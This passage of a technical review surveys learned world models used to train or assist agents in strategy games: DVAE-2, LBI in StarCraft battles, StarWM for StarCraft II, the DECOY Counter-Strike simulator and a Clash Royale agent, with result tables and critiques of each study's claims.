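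The same paper applied the model to Deep Line Wars, a simplified strategy game. Each player buys mercenaries, who march towards the enemy base, and builds towers that shoot at the other side's mercenaries. The researchers recorded games in which both players acted randomly, and added a memory network to the model so it could follow movement.

For Deep Line Wars, Andersen and colleagues show only pairs of real and generated images. After 6,000 episodes of training, the model could place towers and units "to some degree". They also report that it had difficulty with sequences longer than eight steps in games with continuous movement, which they say include Deep Line Wars. They trained no agent on the Deep Line Wars images, so the maze results are the paper's only evidence about training agents on generated images.

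### DVAE-2 and Andersen's thesis

A year later, the same researchers let the agent choose its own actions. Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2019), in *Towards Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Industry-near Environments*, present DVAE-2, which predicts rewards as well as states. The agent trains in short rollouts that start from recorded states.

The real data comes from a predefined policy, such as the program that already runs a warehouse. The system collects more of this data during training, but the agent being trained doesn't influence it. Researchers could record all of it beforehand, so the design is close to offline training.

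One study compared DVAE-2, which used PPO to train its agent, with ordinary PPO and DQN agents trained in the real environments. Each agent had 12 training runs. In Deep RTS, a strategy-game engine, the only task was to harvest 500 units of wood before time ran out. DVAE-2 needed less real data than PPO but finished with a lower score. In Deep Line Wars, on a small 11×11 map, DVAE-2 did slightly better than PPO, but DQN beat both.

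The paper nevertheless concludes that DVAE-2 did at least as well as PPO in every test, which contradicts its result for Deep RTS. It also doesn't compare the agent with a clone of the predefined policy, so it's unclear whether the agent improved on the behaviour in its data. Harvesting wood tests little of what makes strategy games hard, because the agent doesn't have to beat an opponent.

In another extension, *Increasing sample efficiency in deep reinforcement learning using generative environment modelling* (2020), Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo added a generative adversarial network, in which one network is trained to distinguish real codes from generated ones and another is trained to generate codes that the first classifies as real. This produces sharper images than a variational autoencoder but makes training less stable, so they also averaged the model's weights over the course of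 training.

Andersen's later doctoral thesis at the University of Agder, *Advances in Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real Time Strategy Games*, presents four model-based algorithms. Two of them aim to make learning safer in systems where mistakes have serious consequences.

### Training StarCraft squads in a learned simulator

The strongest evidence that agents can learn a strategy game from generated states comes from small StarCraft battles. In *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained squads inside a simulator learned from recordings, then tested them in the real game. The researchers call their method Learning before Interaction (LBI).

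The battles come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. In one battle, five marines fight six. The agents don't build bases or manage an economy, so these tasks test tactics more than strategy.

Liu and colleagues recorded battles on ten maps, played by agents that were exploring different ways to fight. They converted each state into a picture and trained a transformer to predict the next picture, the next state and each agent's view. The recordings contain the full state of the battle, and the model predicts each agent's view from it. Unlike a model trained on one player's view, it doesn't have to infer what the fog of war hides.

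A separate network supplies the rewards. It learns to predict higher rewards for recorded battles and lower rewards for battles fought by the current agents. Each recorded battle includes a description of its outcome, such as the enemy's remaining health, so even a lost battle can serve as a good example of how to reach that outcome.

The simulator also blanks out a unit's later actions and observations once the unit's predicted health falls below zero. This prevents errors like a *Street Fighter* character continuing to attack with no health.

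The table gives average win rates in the real game, calculated from the paper's results for each map.

| Method | How it learns | Nine training maps | Ten new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copies all recorded actions | 9% | – |
| MA-TREX | Learns rewards from ranked recordings | 40% | 34% |
| MAPT | Learns rewards from a scripted teacher's preferences | 52% | – |
| MADT | Copies actions that lead to high returns | 61% | 34% |
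| LBI | Practises in the learned simulator | 86% | 59% |

LBI had the highest win rate on all nine training maps and on eight of the ten new maps. MADT was slightly ahead on the other two. The behavior-cloned agent is a weak baseline here because it copied the bad play in the recordings along with the good, but MADT is a much stronger baseline.

In a second comparison, LBI beat five offline reinforcement-learning methods on all four maps. Its smallest lead was a return of 20.5 against 19.3, and its largest was 19.0 against 10.4. The other methods learned from the game's own damage-based rewards, while LBI used its learned rewards. When Liu and colleagues gave LBI the game's rewards instead, its average return on four training maps fell from 19.5 to 16.7.

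Part of LBI's advantage therefore comes from better rewards. A fairer comparison would give the same learned rewards to an offline learner that uses only the recordings. MA-TREX and MAPT, which also learn rewards, come closest to this. Both did much worse than LBI, but they learn the rewards differently.

#### What happened without safeguards

LBI has two safeguards against exploiting the model. One is a behaviour prior like Dreamer 4's. The other penalises large predicted rewards for all possible actions, which makes the reward network less likely to give high rewards to actions that its training data barely covers. Liu and colleagues removed each in turn and measured the average return on four training maps and four new ones.

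| Version | Training maps | New maps |
|---|---|---|
| Full LBI | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Without the behaviour prior | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Without the limit on rewards | 17.9 | 14.8 |
| Without either | 12.4 | 9.8 |

On the training maps, agents kept most of their performance with only one of the two safeguards, limiting the rewards or staying close to recorded behaviour, but removing both cut the return by more than a third. The result is useful because most tests of such safeguards have used simulated robots. It is consistent with model exploitation, though comparing the agents' returns in the simulator and in the real game would show this more directly. On new maps, limiting the rewards mattered more than staying close to recorded behaviour.

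Predicting the change from the current state, rather than the whole next state, also made the model much more accurate. If a marine moves from position 0.500 to 0.510, a 1% error in the predicted position puts it off by about 0.005, half the distance it moved, while a 1% error in the predicted change puts it off by only 0.0001. Without this technique, the average prediction error rose from 0.016 to 0.434, and the agents' return fell from 18.9 to 14.3.

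Removing the pictures lowered the return only from 18.9 to 18.6, so almost all of the useful information was in the numerical state. The generated pictures showed no obvious build-up of errors over 40 steps in the examples that Liu and colleagues present, but their quality seems to have contributed little to the agents' success.

### StarWM and full games of StarCraft

A full game adds an economy, base building and the fog of war. In *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built StarWM, a language model that predicts what a player will see five seconds later. Its input and output are text, typically listing the player's minerals and gas, the tasks in progress, the player's units and buildings, and any visible enemies.

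The researchers recorded 100 games between a scripted player and the game's built-in AI, all on one map with both sides playing the same faction. They cut the recordings into about 50,000 training examples, each containing the current observation, the player's actions over the next five seconds and the observation that followed. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on these examples.

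#### What it predicts well and badly

For amounts such as minerals, the error is the difference between the true value y and the prediction ŷ, divided by their average:

error = |y − ŷ| / [ (|y| + |ŷ|) / 2 ]

Predicting 83 minerals when the player has 100 gives an error of 0.19. For positions, the measure pairs each predicted unit or building with a real one of the same type and adds up the distances. Each unpaired unit or building, whether missing or invented, adds 90.5, the length of the map's diagonal. The measure divides this total by the combined number of real and predicted units and buildings. If a model predicts three marines when there are two, and the two pairs are 4 and 6 apart, the score is (4 + 6 + 90.5) / 5, or 20.1.

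The table compares StarWM with Qwen3-32B, a larger language model with no training on StarCraft predictions, and with a baseline that copies the current observation. Lower values are better in every row except the second.

| Measure | Copying | Qwen3-32B | StarWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals, relative error | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Tasks in progress, F1 score (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
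| Progress of tasks, error in percentage points | 24.8 | 24.3 | 0.4 |
| Health of own units, error in percentage points | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Health of enemy units, error in percentage points | 9.2 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Positions of own units and buildings | 8.4 | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| Positions of enemy units and buildings | 16.1 | 17.8 | 18.1 |

StarWM predicts the player's own side well. For example, it learned the game's fixed construction times almost exactly. But it predicts enemy positions less accurately than simply copying the current observation does. When Zhang and colleagues gave a version of the model two additional, earlier observations, its score for enemy positions improved only from 18.1 to 17.9 (lower is better). The gap was wider on a larger, unseen map, where StarWM scored 22.0 and copying scored 18.2.

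The measure may be part of the reason. When a player's army moves into hidden territory, StarWM sometimes predicts enemy units there, which is a sensible guess. Suppose an enemy unit appears in 40% of such cases. A model that never predicts it is wrong 40% of the time, and its average penalty before dividing is 36.2. A model that predicts it at random in 40% of cases matches the true frequency, but it is wrong 48% of the time, and its average penalty is at least 43.4.

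The second model could still be better for training an agent. If hidden enemies never appeared in the model, the agent would have no reason to learn to scout or avoid ambushes. A fidelity test for games with hidden information should therefore check how often and in what numbers enemies appear, as well as how well each prediction matches a single recorded future.

#### Better decisions during play

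Zhang and colleagues used StarWM to help a language model play. The player model proposes an action, StarWM predicts the result five seconds ahead, and the player model then keeps or changes its choice. In one case, the player model proposed building a supply depot, which raises the limit on army size. StarWM predicted that this would leave only 50 minerals, although the player still had room for more units. The player model trained a worker instead.

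The table gives win rates over 20 games per setting against three levels of the built-in AI.

| Player model | Hard | Harder | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B with StarWM | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B with StarWM | 50% | 40% | 50% |

With the larger player model, StarWM raised the win rate by 15 to 30 percentage points. Each gain is based on only 20 games and could be due to chance. In total, however, the larger model won 28 of 60 games with StarWM and 13 of 60 without it, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

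Some of the improvement may come from letting the player model revise its action. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the smaller player model against the very hard AI. It won none of its 20 games alone, one when it could revise its action without a prediction, two with predictions from an untrained Qwen3-8B, and four with StarWM. These differences are too small to show how much the predictions helped. Revision alone produced most of the improvement in managing the economy. It cut the time during which the player couldn't build more units from 59% of the game to 9%, and StarWM lowered this to 6%.

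The researchers paused the game while the models ran, as is usual for language models playing StarCraft. With the smaller player model, a decision took 11.6 seconds on average with StarWM and 2.0 seconds without it. StarWM predicted five seconds ahead, so in real time the predicted period would have ended before the player acted.

These results aren't evidence about offline training on generated states, because the player model never learned from StarWM's predictions. Every prediction started from a real observation, so errors could not compound. The recorded games lasted more than ten minutes on average, so simulating a whole game would take about 130 consecutive predictions. StarWM also does not predict rewards separately. An agent trained inside it would face an imitation of the built-in AI, the only opponent in the recordings.

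### A Counter-Strike simulator and a Clash Royale player

Some systems use learned models or synthetic images in strategic games without training an agent on generated states. *A Data-Driven Discretized CS:GO Simulation Environment* (Wang, Ustun and McGroarty, 2025) describes DECOY, a simulator of the team shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. They designed it for research on tactics, so its agents choose only where to move.

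Most of DECOY is ordinary software, including the map and the physics. Two learned networks replace aiming and shooting. One predicts whether a player will hurt an opponent, and the other generates the amount of damage and the body part hit. The researchers chose a generative model for the second network because a network that predicted a single number tended to give values close to the average.

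Wang and colleagues tested their simulator, DECOY, by replaying the movements of professional players. The same team won as in the original game 91% of the time, although sometimes for different reasons. On average, the simulated players died 12.8 seconds too early or too late, and errors in movement led to errors in combat and in planting the bomb. The replays tested only movements that people had made. Wang and colleagues propose DECOY for training agents, but they didn't train any in their experiments.

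In *Clash Royale*, a mobile strategy game, two players use cards to place troops on a battlefield. *Playing Non-Embedded Card-Based Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that plays the game from the phone's screen. To train an object detector to recognise 150 kinds of object, the researchers cut out images of troops, towers and other items and pasted them onto empty battlefields, which saved them from labelling thousands of training images by hand.

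These synthetic images don't show actions or their consequences, so an agent can't practise on them. The agent learned its policy from 105 recorded games against the built-in AI, by predicting the actions that had led to given returns. It won at most two of 20 games (10%). Wu and colleagues used tests in the real game to pick the best version of each agent from the first ten rounds of training.
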